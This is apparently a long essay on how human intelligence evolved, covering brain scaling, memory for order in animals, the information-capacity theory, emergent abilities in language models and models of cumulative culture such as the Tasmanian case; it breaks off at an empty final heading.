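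Herculano-Houzel concluded that humans have a scaled-up primate brain. The human brain is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a 2014 study, it has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. It also has the expected ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to neurons elsewhere, and some other primates have a higher ratio.

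Having more neurons does not guarantee that an animal is cleverer. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times as many as in a human. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain had only about 6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex alone.

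Going from 28 billion neurons to 86 billion may not have required much genetic change. Neurons come from progenitor cells, which first multiply by each dividing into two more progenitors. Each extra round of division doubles the pool, so if each progenitor still produced the same number of neurons, fewer than two extra rounds would account for the difference. If this period lengthened slightly, only some cells would divide again, so the number of neurons could have risen in small steps.

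Counts of human cortical neurons are uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, cites three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. In each study, the person with the most neurons had at least about twice as many as the person with the fewest. Some of that spread may be measurement error. But if people with half as many cortical neurons as others still learn to talk and reason, any threshold for human thought must lie below the human range.

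Scaling up also changes a brain's wiring. If the number of neurons triples but each keeps the same number of connections, each neuron connects to only a third as large a share of the others. Large brains therefore tend to divide into more specialised regions. Some differences between species look more specific than that. In *The evolution of the arcuate fasciculus revealed with comparative DTI* (2008), James Rilling and colleagues used brain scans of humans, chimpanzees and macaques to compare a bundle of fibres that links the frontal and temporal lobes. The bundle reached much further into a part of the temporal lobe involved in word meaning in humans than in the other two species.

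The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, may also have grown disproportionately in humans. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (2014) repeats the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann's estimate that it makes up nearly 30 per cent of the human neocortex and 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's. These figures are about a century old. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that the human prefrontal cortex mostly continues a trend present in other apes, in which this region grows faster than the rest as brains get larger.

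The types of cell have changed less. *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features* (Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues, 2023) examined gene activity in individual cells from one area of the cortex in five primate species. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas had very similar sets of cell types, and only a few hundred genes were active in a pattern unique to humans. This fits the idea that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, although a few hundred genes could still change how cells connect in important ways.

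### From larger brains to better self-control

Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, compared 567 animals from 36 species on two tests. In one, each animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then switched to a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food. In the other test, they repeatedly hid food in one container, then moved it to another while the animal watched. An animal that still searched the first container had failed to suppress a habit.

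Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain size predicted the scores better than brain size relative to the body. Crows and their relatives don't fit this pattern. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) found that ravens did as well as chimpanzees on the cylinder test, despite having far smaller brains. Bird brains pack neurons very tightly, so these species fit the pattern much better when brains are compared by number of neurons instead of volume.

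This is still a correlation across species that also differ in lifespan, diet and upbringing. An animal may hit a transparent wall because it has never encountered one before, rather than because it lacks self-control. Self-control is also very different from grammar. The study gives reason to think that more neurons improve a simple general skill, which is the least controversial part of the argument.

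### The information-capacity theory

Cantlon and Piantadosi go much further, arguing that an inherited increase in general information capacity is enough to explain every distinctively human ability. They reject what they call "silver bullet" theories, which trace human thought to one special ability such as grammar, inferring what others think, or comparing relations. Each theory may explain the ability it focuses on, but an inborn ability for grammar would not by itself explain tool use or mathematics. A theory that proposed a separate inborn ability for every human skill could account for any skill after the fact but would predict very little.

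The theory predicts that other species should have some success on tests of abilities thought to be unique to humans, and that humans should outperform them even on basic tests of learning and memory. It also predicts that small increases in capacity should sometimes produce new behaviour, rather than just better scores on old tasks.

The partial successes of apes and crows described earlier fit the first prediction. So does a study in which some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only children aged three and four learned the third. Partial success is weak support, though, because rival theories, including that of Penn and colleagues, also allow for apes to succeed at some tasks.

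Memory tests support the second prediction more directly. People can learn more than 2,500 pictures in a five-hour session. Pigeons needed 700 sessions to learn 1,000 pictures, and baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. On another task, pigeons' memories faded about three times as fast as monkeys', and monkeys' about three times as fast as people's. These results and the learning-rate tests make it hard to argue that humans differ from other primates only in some specialised form of reasoning.

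But these tests don't give a single figure for capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that humans have 50 times the memory capacity of baboons, and elsewhere write that evolution doubled human information processing. Both could be right if they measure different things, but then "capacity" refers to several quantities. The reasoning also becomes circular if researchers infer low capacity from an animal's failure at a task and then use low capacity to explain that failure. Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that capacity is hard to measure. Among other methods, they suggest testing how accurately different species predict the next item in a sequence, and using that accuracy to calculate how much information each has picked up.

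Their biological account attributes the increase in capacity to a greater density of neurons in the human cortex. But *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* found that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, which suggests that it is larger rather than more densely packed. The theory could still hold, because more neurons might raise capacity even without greater density.

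If one general capacity affects many abilities, we might expect individual animals that do well on one test to do well on others. People's scores show this pattern. Psychologists call the shared component *g*, and it typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in human test scores. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) found evidence consistent with a similar component in rodents and primates, but cautioned that researchers still had to show that it measures general intelligence, especially in primates. Such a component would be at best indirect evidence about differences between species, because, as Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge, those may have other causes than differences within a species.

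Children provide some evidence for the third prediction. In one study of three- to five-year-olds, the number of relations that children could handle at once explained 80 per cent of the age-related variation in their scores on false-belief tests, even though the tests of relations did not involve other minds. Children's grasp of false beliefs, which looks like a separate new ability when it appears, may therefore come from the development of one general capacity. However, language and experience also grow at that age, and a correlation can't show which of the three is responsible.

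### Why a fourth item can matter

Cantlon and Piantadosi illustrate the third prediction with the sequence ABAB, which is AB repeated. A learner that can hold only three items first has ABA in memory and then, when the next item arrives, BAB. It never holds two complete copies of AB at once, so it cannot compare them. With room for a fourth item, the learner can hold both copies, compare them and detect the pattern.

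Remembering a fourth item matters for finding the structure of ABAB, but it isn't always necessary for continuing the sequence. A learner that can remember only one item could discover that B follows A and A follows B, and continue correctly forever. It would not, however, represent ABAB as two copies of a unit, and could not recognise CDCD as the same arrangement.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also use a computer model to ask how much memory a learner needs before it can find any pattern at all. The model looks for a short program that generates the data it has received. For example, it can describe ABBABBABB as

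repeat(pair(A, pair(B, B)), 3)

The program joins two Bs, puts an A in front and repeats the result three times. A learner that finds a program shorter than the data has discovered a regularity. Here, it can extend the sequence by changing the 3 to a 4. If no shorter program exists, the learner's best option is to memorise the data.

Storing a rule instead of a sequence saves no memory when the sequence is very short. As a rough measure, we can count each letter, number and operation as one unit. The program above has seven units (one "repeat", two "pairs", three letters and a number) and the sequence has nine, so the program is shorter. With only two copies, ABBABB, the program still has seven units but the sequence has six, so memorising the sequence takes less memory.

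Cantlon and Piantadosi compared every short sequence with the shortest program that generates it. In general, the programs became shorter than the sequences only once the learner's memory exceeded four or five items. Below that threshold, even an ideal learner would find little structure in the world. The threshold effect does not depend on any special ability for language or social life.

The threshold's exact position depends on which operations the model has. By the crude count, a program for ABAB has five parts for four letters, so a rule becomes shorter than the sequence only at ABABAB. A model with a built-in "do it twice" operation could find the rule in a shorter sequence. Nobody knows which operations a chimpanzee's brain has, so the model cannot show whether chimpanzees fall above or below the threshold. It is also unclear when children reach it. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that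 children begin to handle four-part relations between ages three and five, but also cite work that puts this at eleven.

Some chimpanzees seem to remember more than five items. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, tested a young chimpanzee named Ayumu with numerals scattered over a touchscreen. After a fraction of a second, white squares covered the numerals, and he had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. With the shortest exposures, he was more accurate than university students.

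Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In a version of the task that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, chimpanzees trained for a year, completing about 10,000 trials in sessions of 50, while people did two sessions. With six numerals, the chimpanzees were right 65 per cent of the time and the people 80 per cent. With five, the chimpanzees were generally within the human range. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) later found that people who practised could match Ayumu. The task is therefore not good evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than humans. But according to the model, patterns begin to appear when an animal can remember four or five items, and an animal that remembers five or six places is above that threshold.

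### Remembering what came first

One way to resolve this difficulty is to distinguish remembering several things from remembering the order in which they happened. Ayumu saw all the numerals at once, so he did not have to remember the order in which they appeared. Johan Lind, Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist think that other animals have trouble when things arrive one after another, and that an accurate memory for order sets humans apart.

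*Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collects 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. The animals had to respond to one sequence of lights or sounds and not to others. Rats can learn to tell two single stimuli apart in 10 to 50 trials, but may need thousands to tell A-then-B from B-then-A. In one comparison, people passed 95 per cent accuracy within 25 trials per sequence, while pigeons took 1,000 to reach 85 per cent. In another, people reached 90 per cent after 30 trials per sequence, while macaques reached only 70 per cent after 400.

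Ghirlanda and colleagues propose that animals have no record of order, only a fading trace of each stimulus. If m is the strength of a trace, from 0 to 1, and m′ is how fast it changes, then

m′ = r_up (1 − m) while the stimulus is present, and

m′ = −r_down m while it is absent.

The two constants set how fast the trace builds up and fades. Suppose, for illustration, that each appearance closes 80 per cent of the gap between the trace and 1, and that each equal period of absence halves the trace. At the end of a two-item sequence, the animal has these traces:

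| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| BA | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| AA | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 |

The distance between two sequences is the straight-line distance between their points on a graph with the two traces as its axes. Sequences that lie close together should be hard to tell apart, so an animal trained to respond to AB should make the most mistakes with BB and the fewest with AA. Dogs and pigeons showed this pattern. If memory had a separate slot for each position, BA would instead be the furthest from AB, because it differs in both positions. Across 68 sets of results, the trace model's predictions were off by 5.9 percentage points on average.

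This result fits poorly with Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory, although they cite the study in support of it. A general increase in capacity from pigeons to monkeys to humans should produce a graded improvement, but Ghirlanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the animal species and a very large one between them and humans. The experiments varied so much that a moderate difference between monkeys and pigeons could have been missed, but the pattern looks more like a difference in how humans store order than a steady increase in memory capacity.

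None of the tests in the 2017 data was designed to check the model in great apes. Lind, Vinken and colleagues therefore tested four bonobos in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (2023). A screen showed either the target sequence, blue then yellow, or one of the three other possible sequences of these colours. The bonobo had to press one button for the target and another for the rest. The bonobos failed to learn this in more than 2,000 trials. Five students solved the task almost at once, although their instructions did not mention sequences.

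That is a striking failure, but the bonobos had less practice than it may seem. The pigeons that reached 85 per cent had 4,000 trials, 1,000 with each of four sequences. One of the four bonobos was also Kanzi, who could usually tell a spoken request from the same request with its objects reversed, so he must have had some ability to use order. He may have understood the requests using fading memory traces, or he may have found it easier to attend to order when it determined what he was being asked to do.

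Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, investigated the second possibility. They showed chimpanzees an opaque upright tube on top of a box. An experimenter dropped two items into the tube, one after another, each either a balled-up paper towel or a piece of food. If the towel went in before the food, it blocked the tube and kept the food within reach. Otherwise, any food fell into the box, and the chimpanzee did better to choose a small, certain reward instead. For comparison, other participants saw the same actions but got any reward from a separate box, so the order predicted the reward without causing it.

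One chimpanzee, Masindi, passed the causal version after 324 trials. None of the chimpanzees assigned to the other version finished the test, so their results on the two versions couldn't be compared. People did better with the causal link. Adults averaged 81 per cent correct with it and 69 per cent without, and children aged 3 to 11 averaged 78 and 52 per cent. Children without the causal link didn't do as well as those with it until age 11. If human beings have an inborn memory for order, it evidently doesn't make every task about order easy for six-year-olds.

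Reindl and colleagues conclude that earlier tests partly measured whether an animal realises that order matters, not just whether it can remember the order. Masindi may not have remembered the order, since he could have pictured a blocked tube after the towel went in and then needed to remember only that. He was also one of only three chimpanzees that completed the causal test, and the gap between chimpanzees and adult humans remained large. The study weakens the claim that animals have no faithful memory for order, but it doesn't show that they have one.

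Budgerigars raise a different problem for both theories. In an earlier experiment, five of six birds learned to distinguish XYX from XXY sound sequences and could immediately do the same with new sounds. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, object that the experimenters still rewarded correct answers when testing the new sounds, so the birds could have been learning during the test. Watanabe and Tsuji (2026), in *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task*, repeated the experiment with pictures. Two of their four birds failed the basic training after more than 10,000 trials, and the only one that finished showed no sign of applying the pattern to new pictures. Eight of ten students learned the pattern in an average of 28.5 trials and applied it perfectly to new pictures.

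If both results hold, budgerigars can find a pattern in sounds that they miss in pictures, perhaps because they learn new calls throughout life. This difference is hard to reconcile with one general capacity, or with a trace memory that works the same way for every stimulus.

A better memory for order also gives an animal more to learn, which may explain why it did not evolve more often. Lind and Jon-And point out that an animal that can distinguish n stimuli and remembers sequences of length d may have to learn what to do in as many as n^d situations. With 20 stimuli, there are 20 situations for single items, 400 for pairs and 8,000 for triples. Most of those sequences never occur or don't matter, but the animal has to learn which ones matter. A short-lived bird would waste much of its life doing this. Hominins had more time and help to learn, because they had long childhoods and adults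 to guide them, and each additional item they could remember in a sequence could have been useful by itself.

### What computing theory can prove

Cantlon and Piantadosi support their argument with theorems about computers. A pattern is called regular if a machine can check it with a fixed number of memory states. "A and B alternate" is regular, because the machine has to store only the last letter. "Some number of As, followed by the same number of Bs" is not regular, because the machine has to count the As and there is no limit to how many there might be.

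According to one theorem, a machine can recognise only regular patterns if its memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of its input. Machines whose memory grows at that rate can recognise some non-regular patterns. With base-2 logarithms, log(log n) rises only from 4 to 5 as the input grows from 65,536 symbols to about 4.3 billion. A related result, the space hierarchy theorem, is that machines whose memory grows faster can solve more problems. By contrast, a second memory tape does not let a machine solve any problem that it could not solve with one. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that small differences in the amount of memory can produce differences in kind.

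The theorems are sound, but they compare how fast memory grows as the input gets longer. A brain's memory does not grow with the length of a sentence, and a machine with fixed memory, however large, can recognise only regular patterns. By Cantlon and Piantadosi's own definition, then, human and chimpanzee brains belong to the same class, and tripling the number of neurons does not change that.

Adding memory to a machine with a fixed amount improves it gradually. A two-bit counter can count to 3, so it can check that three As precede three Bs, but not that four As precede four Bs. A third bit lets it count to 7, and a fourth to 15. Each added bit lets the machine handle longer cases of the pattern, but no fixed number of bits is enough for all of them. People show a similar limit when they give up on sentences such as "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed".

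There is a fair case for calling the difference between a person who understands counting and an animal that has memorised the cases up to three a difference in kind. The person has a procedure that would work on larger numbers if they had more memory, and the animal does not. Computer scientists treat a laptop as a machine with unlimited memory for the same reason, though its memory is finite. But this difference lies in how memory is organised, and we can't use theorems about the amount of memory to predict when an evolving brain will become organised that way.

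### Changes in how information flows

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) focus on organisation in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*. They argue that the great changes in the history of animal minds altered the routes information takes through the nervous system, and that each new arrangement made it possible for later species to evolve further abilities.

They describe five such changes. The first nervous systems, like those of jellyfish and hydras, were nets with no centre, in which a sensation mostly produced a local response. Flatworms and their relatives then gained a brain that collects information from the senses and sends commands to the body. In insects, information also travels in loops, so a signal can persist after its cause has gone, and the insect can connect events separated in time. Vertebrates have several looping systems that work on the same information in parallel. For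 example, the cortex can select a goal while the cerebellum refines the movement. The final change, which they attribute to humans, is reflection, in which a brain can represent its own way of handling a task and change it, much as a computer program can rewrite part of itself.

A loop in a network of neurons can add processing steps without adding neurons, because it sends a signal through the same cells again. This takes more time, but a network without loops would need another layer of cells for each further step. The loop may first evolve because it takes fewer resources to run, with descendants using it for new kinds of memory only later.

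Barron and colleagues propose that each rearrangement first helped an animal do what it already did, but more efficiently or reliably. This is consistent with Wallace's point that selection cannot prepare an animal for future needs. They add that the changes need not have been sudden, so the proposal is compatible with gradual evolution.

Of the five arrangements, only reflection is relevant to the difference between humans and chimpanzees, since both species have the other four. It is also the least supported. Anatomists can trace the loops in a fly's brain, but nobody has identified the circuit that makes a human brain reflective or shown that apes lack it. Barron and colleagues call their proposals accounts of how the changes might have happened. They also leave open whether reflection made language possible or the reverse.

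The two theories are compatible in principle. More neurons could make room for a new arrangement, which could in turn make better use of them. Researchers could distinguish between the theories by comparing two species with similar numbers of cortical neurons but differently organised brains. A large difference in what the two species could learn, rather than in how fast they learned it, would favour Barron and colleagues' theory.

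### Sudden abilities in neural networks

Researchers can enlarge artificial neural networks step by step, which they can't do with a chimpanzee's brain. They usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable values that act somewhat like the strengths of connections between neurons. As networks grow and learn from more data, their average error falls smoothly and predictably, but researchers disagree about whether particular abilities appear suddenly along the way.

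In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that some abilities are emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger ones have them. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost no three-digit sums right, but accuracy rose sharply at that size. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller versions' results.

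Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had created the jump. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a point only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right half the time, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right about 0.1 per cent of the time (0.5¹⁰). At 80 per cent per digit, it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent. Steady improvement on single digits therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's sums, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks just by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

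The same thing could happen in tests of animals. An experimenter who records only whether an ape completed all five steps of a task will keep recording failures while the ape improves at each step. Some apparent differences in kind between species may come from this all-or-nothing scoring.

But the reply does not show that every threshold is an illusion, because partial success often brings no benefit in nature either. A chimpanzee that carries out four of the five actions needed to crack a nut gets no food. When success depends on a whole chain of steps, small, gradual improvements in each step can abruptly turn a useless behaviour into one that helps the animal survive, and selection acts on the result.

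Researchers later found some jumps that remain when the scoring changes. For *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same network from different random starting points. On some tasks, the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned a general solution and one that had not, with few in between. As the networks got larger, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump even though the odds of success were changing gradually.

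Networks learn very differently from animals, and such experiments cannot show what happened in hominins. They do suggest that an ability could be all or nothing in each individual and still spread gradually through a population. A few members of one generation might acquire it, then slightly more in the next, without the whole population gaining it in any single generation. The debate between gradual change and sudden abilities tends to overlook this possibility.

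## How culture widens a small inherited difference

An ability that first appears in a few individuals can spread when their descendants inherit the genes that make it possible, or when other members of the group learn the resulting skill. A helpful gene takes many generations to become common, but a whole group can learn a useful technique in a season, and those who learn it can improve it.

Many animals have culture in the sense that members of a group learn habits from one another. In cumulative culture, people keep building on what they learn from others, until the group has skills that no member could have invented alone. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* calls this the "ratchet effect" because each generation starts where the last one stopped.

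No astronomer could start with sand and ore and work out how to make glass, grind lenses and cast metal fittings within one lifetime. Using telescopes and proofs to compare humans with chimpanzees therefore means comparing a single chimpanzee with thousands of years of work by many people.

Genetic and cultural inheritance can also strengthen each other. Suppose some hominins copied their elders a little more accurately than others. Their group would lose fewer skills, so its young would have more worth learning. The best learners among them would gain more from their ability and leave more children, and the next generation would copy slightly better still. Each step is small, and the growing stock of skills keeps selection favoring better learners. That would help explain why hominin brains grew for so long, which the breeder's equation takes as given.

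### Why copying accuracy matters

As a hypothetical illustration, suppose a skill survives from each generation to the next with probability f. It then lasts 1/(1 − f) generations on average, counting the one that invented it. If f is 0.8, the average is 5 generations, and the skill has about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten generations after its invention. Raising f to 0.99 increases the average to 100 generations and the chance of surviving those ten to about 90 per cent. The longer a skill lasts, the more likely somebody is to improve it.

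If the group also invents one skill per generation, in the long run it will have about 5 skills at the lower accuracy and 100 at the higher. Doubling the rate of invention at the lower accuracy would only raise the total to 10. Two equally inventive species could therefore differ twentyfold in how many skills they have. Each gain in accuracy extends a skill's life by more than the last, though there is no threshold effect. Going from 0.80 to 0.81 adds about a quarter of a generation, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 50.

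Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland came to a similar conclusion in 2012 with a computer model, in which copying accuracy affected the growth of culture more than the rate of invention did. According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, learners who copy poorly have to reinvent much of each skill, and the time this takes limits how much a culture can hold.

### A simulation of brains and culture growing together

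Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, tested whether the whole loop could work. They simulated 50 groups, each starting with ten individuals, for 200,000 generations, or 5 to 6 million years at human generation lengths. Each individual's brain size limits how much useful knowledge it can hold. Larger brains also raise the risk of dying before reproducing. Without any knowledge, an individual with a brain of size 50 has a 25 per cent chance of dying before it can reproduce, and one with a brain of size 100 is certain to die. Knowledge lowers that risk, so a large brain is an advantage only if the individual has knowledge to store in it. Knowledge also lets a group support more members.

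Individuals can learn alone or from others. A lone learner gains knowledge in proportion to its brain size. A copier gains, on average, a fixed fraction of what its teacher knows, but the amount varies randomly, so a few copiers end up knowing more than their teachers. Brain size and the tendency to copy are heritable and can mutate.

Most simulated species came to rely mainly on individual learning. In a few species, increases in brain size, knowledge and group size reinforced one another. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a species as having cumulative culture if an individual with an average brain had less than a one in 1,000 chance of working out the group's average knowledge without copying others. The fraction of knowledge that copiers retained had the most influence on whether cumulative culture evolved. When everybody started as a copier, it evolved under a wide range of conditions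 once that fraction passed 0.85. When everybody started as an individual learner, which is more realistic, the fraction had to be close to 1.

The starting point matters so much because copying others who know nothing is useless. Even in the runs that began with copiers, lone learners soon took over, and copying became useful only after they had built up some knowledge. This may be why many animals learn a little from each other but so few accumulate culture. It also suggests that the ancestors who entered the loop were already good at solving problems by themselves, as chimpanzees are.

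The requirement of near-perfect accuracy is probably too strict. Muthukrishna and colleagues deliberately made copying harder to evolve by always giving lone learners a second round of learning that copiers could miss. Hominins also began somewhere between the two starting points, because apes already learn from each other. A more serious problem is that the researchers fixed the accuracy of copying at the start of each run, so the simulation shows what accurate copying leads to but not how copying became accurate. They suspect that evolution would have made copying more accurate.

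The results resemble some patterns in real animals. Among simulated species that mostly copy, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, and among those that mostly learn alone it was 0.42. In living primates it is between 0.48 and 0.61. But rival theories about social life also predict that primates in larger groups will have larger brains, so this is weak evidence for the cultural loop in particular. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* points out that the loop could run on almost any skill that is mentally demanding, needs accurate copying and helps people have children. This makes the idea hard to refute by showing that one particular skill came too late.

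### How many people a skill needs

Accuracy isn't the only thing that keeps a skill alive. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that it also depends on how many people are trying to learn. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, but through luck or experiment a few do better, and the next generation copies the best of those. The average skill in the group, z, changes in each generation by

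Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here α is how far the most common result of copying falls short of the original. β is the spread of the results, which is larger when people make very different mistakes. N is the number of people learning from one another, ln is the natural logarithm, and ε is a constant, about 0.577.

The formula combines a loss from imperfect copying with a gain from group size. With the bell-like but lopsided distribution that Henrich chose, the average copy falls short of the best person's skill by α − βε. The best of N people is better than the average by about β ln N, because a larger group is more likely to include a very lucky learner. Skill improves if this gain is larger than the copying loss.

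To find the smallest group that can maintain a skill, we set Δz to zero. This gives ln N = α/β − ε, so the critical number is

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

If α/β is 7, N* is exp(6.423), or about 616 people. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies N* by about 2.7. The table shows how easier and harder skills are affected when a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000.

| Difficulty, α/β | People needed, N* | Change in skill with 4,000 learners | Change in skill with 1,000 learners |
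|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9β | +1.5β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9β | +0.5β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9β | −0.5β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1β | −1.5β |

The same fall in numbers only slows progress in the two easier skills, but the skill with a difficulty of 8 goes from improving to declining. People would then gradually lose that skill or replace it with something simpler, even though they were as intelligent as their ancestors.

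Many children learn mainly from their parents, and Henrich allowed for this by letting only some learners copy the best person. This slows change but leaves N* the same. His formula for this case implies that children who copy their parents lose nothing on average, which seems to conflict with the idea that learners usually lose something when they copy.

### The case of Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas covered the land bridge and left them on an island about 200 kilometres from the mainland. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these, plus hundreds of specialised tools, including spear-throwers, boomerangs and several kinds of net.

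Archaeologists can follow some of the change. A site called Rocky Cape had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago, and then bone tools disappeared. Fish bones became rarer and vanished about 3,800 years ago. Stone tools became somewhat finer, as the model would predict for an easier skill. Henrich estimated that about 800 Tasmanians at a time were learning any given craft. His formula implies that a group of that size would lose any skill with a difficulty above about 7.3.

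Some archaeologists think Tasmanians had no need for the missing tools. Henrich replied by comparing the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who hunted similar animals in a similarly cold and windy place. The Ona and Yahgan fished, sewed capes and moccasins, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject the explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians continued to weave baskets, build bark canoes and make shell necklaces, all of which are harder, whereas Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills should be lost first. The evidence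 that Tasmanians once fished is also in doubt, since another archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich mentions that suggestion himself and says it would only mean that Tasmanians never developed fishing, rather than that they lost it.

A second objection comes from field studies suggesting that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, then from various other people, and not always from the most skilled. In simulations where everyone copies a parent or follows the majority, group size makes no difference. Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that compared population size with other possible influences on the complexity of tools and other culture. Two found that larger populations had more complex technology. The other six found no such effect, and four of those found that only environmental risk mattered.

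Laboratory experiments give more support to Henrich's view. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes studies in which people pass on designs for things such as paper aeroplanes and baskets. Improvements are more likely to accumulate in larger groups, and when people can teach or talk. Group size can therefore matter, but it is doubtful that it explains what happened in Tasmania.

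Whichever side is right about the cause, Aboriginal Tasmanians and mainlanders belonged to the same species, and Henrich assumes they had the same inherited abilities. A tenfold difference in the number of tools can evidently arise without any inherited difference in intelligence, so judging the minds of extinct hominins by their tools calls for caution.

### What other animals can learn from each other

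If accurate copying started the loop, other apes should be worse at it than humans. In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the last and giving a better reward. At least two children reached the third stage in five of the eight groups of children, compared with one of the 33 chimpanzees and none of the capuchins. Cantlon and Piantadosi are therefore nearly right to describe the third stage as one that only children learned. The children also explained the box to one another, copied each other's actions and shared their rewards, and those who received more of this help got further. The result fits the idea of a ratchet, but it doesn't show which kind of help mattered most, and the children had language as well as better copying.

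A stricter claim, known as the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, is that apes never copy techniques, and each ape can only use those it could have invented itself. Watching others may draw its attention to a place or an object, but it then has to work out the method again. Such a species could have local traditions, but its techniques could not improve over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

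van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They built a kind of vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, drop the ball into a hole in the drawer and let the drawer go back, which released some peanuts. For three months, both groups had the machine and about 75 balls. They tried hard, and each group once broke off the lid and ate the peanuts, but none of them worked out the method.

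The researchers then trained one female from each group, which took eight sessions of about 20 minutes. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned to use the machine. Each had seen it done at least nine times, and those who had watched more often tended to learn sooner. Many never learned, including one chimpanzee, Renate, who was nearby for 406 successful demonstrations.

This is good evidence that chimpanzees can learn from others something they would be unlikely to invent, but van Leeuwen and colleagues can't tell whether the chimpanzees copied the actions or only learned that the balls and the drawer mattered. Besides the presence of a trained female, the second phase differed from the first in that the machine was fixed to the mesh of a building and a person handed out the peanuts. Thieves stole most of the video from the first phase, so the evidence for the hundreds of failed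 attempts is largely the researchers' own observation.

Other skills have proved harder to pass on. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* reports that four chimpanzees did not learn to make and use sharp stone flakes from any of six kinds of demonstration by people. Kanzi did learn, but he had grown up among humans. Four animals are also too few to show what chimpanzees in general can do.

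*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports a result similar to that of the vending-machine study, but in an insect. To reach sugar water in a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours in total, and no bee opened one. The researchers could train bees to do it only by putting a temporary reward behind the blue tab.

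The researchers then paired each of 15 untrained bees with a trained one. Five of the 15 learned to open the box, although they had never received a reward for the first push. All five had watched bees that squeezed between the tabs in a single movement, and used the same method. The five bees whose partners pushed the tabs separately all failed. The skill was fragile, since only two of the successful bees went on to open ten or more boxes.

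If a bumblebee can learn from another bee something it would not discover alone, that ability can't be what separates humans from chimpanzees. But in both experiments, people invented the solution and trained the first animals to use it. Neither experiment shows an animal adding a step to what it has learned and passing on the improved version, which a ratchet requires.

### Whether human culture is open-ended

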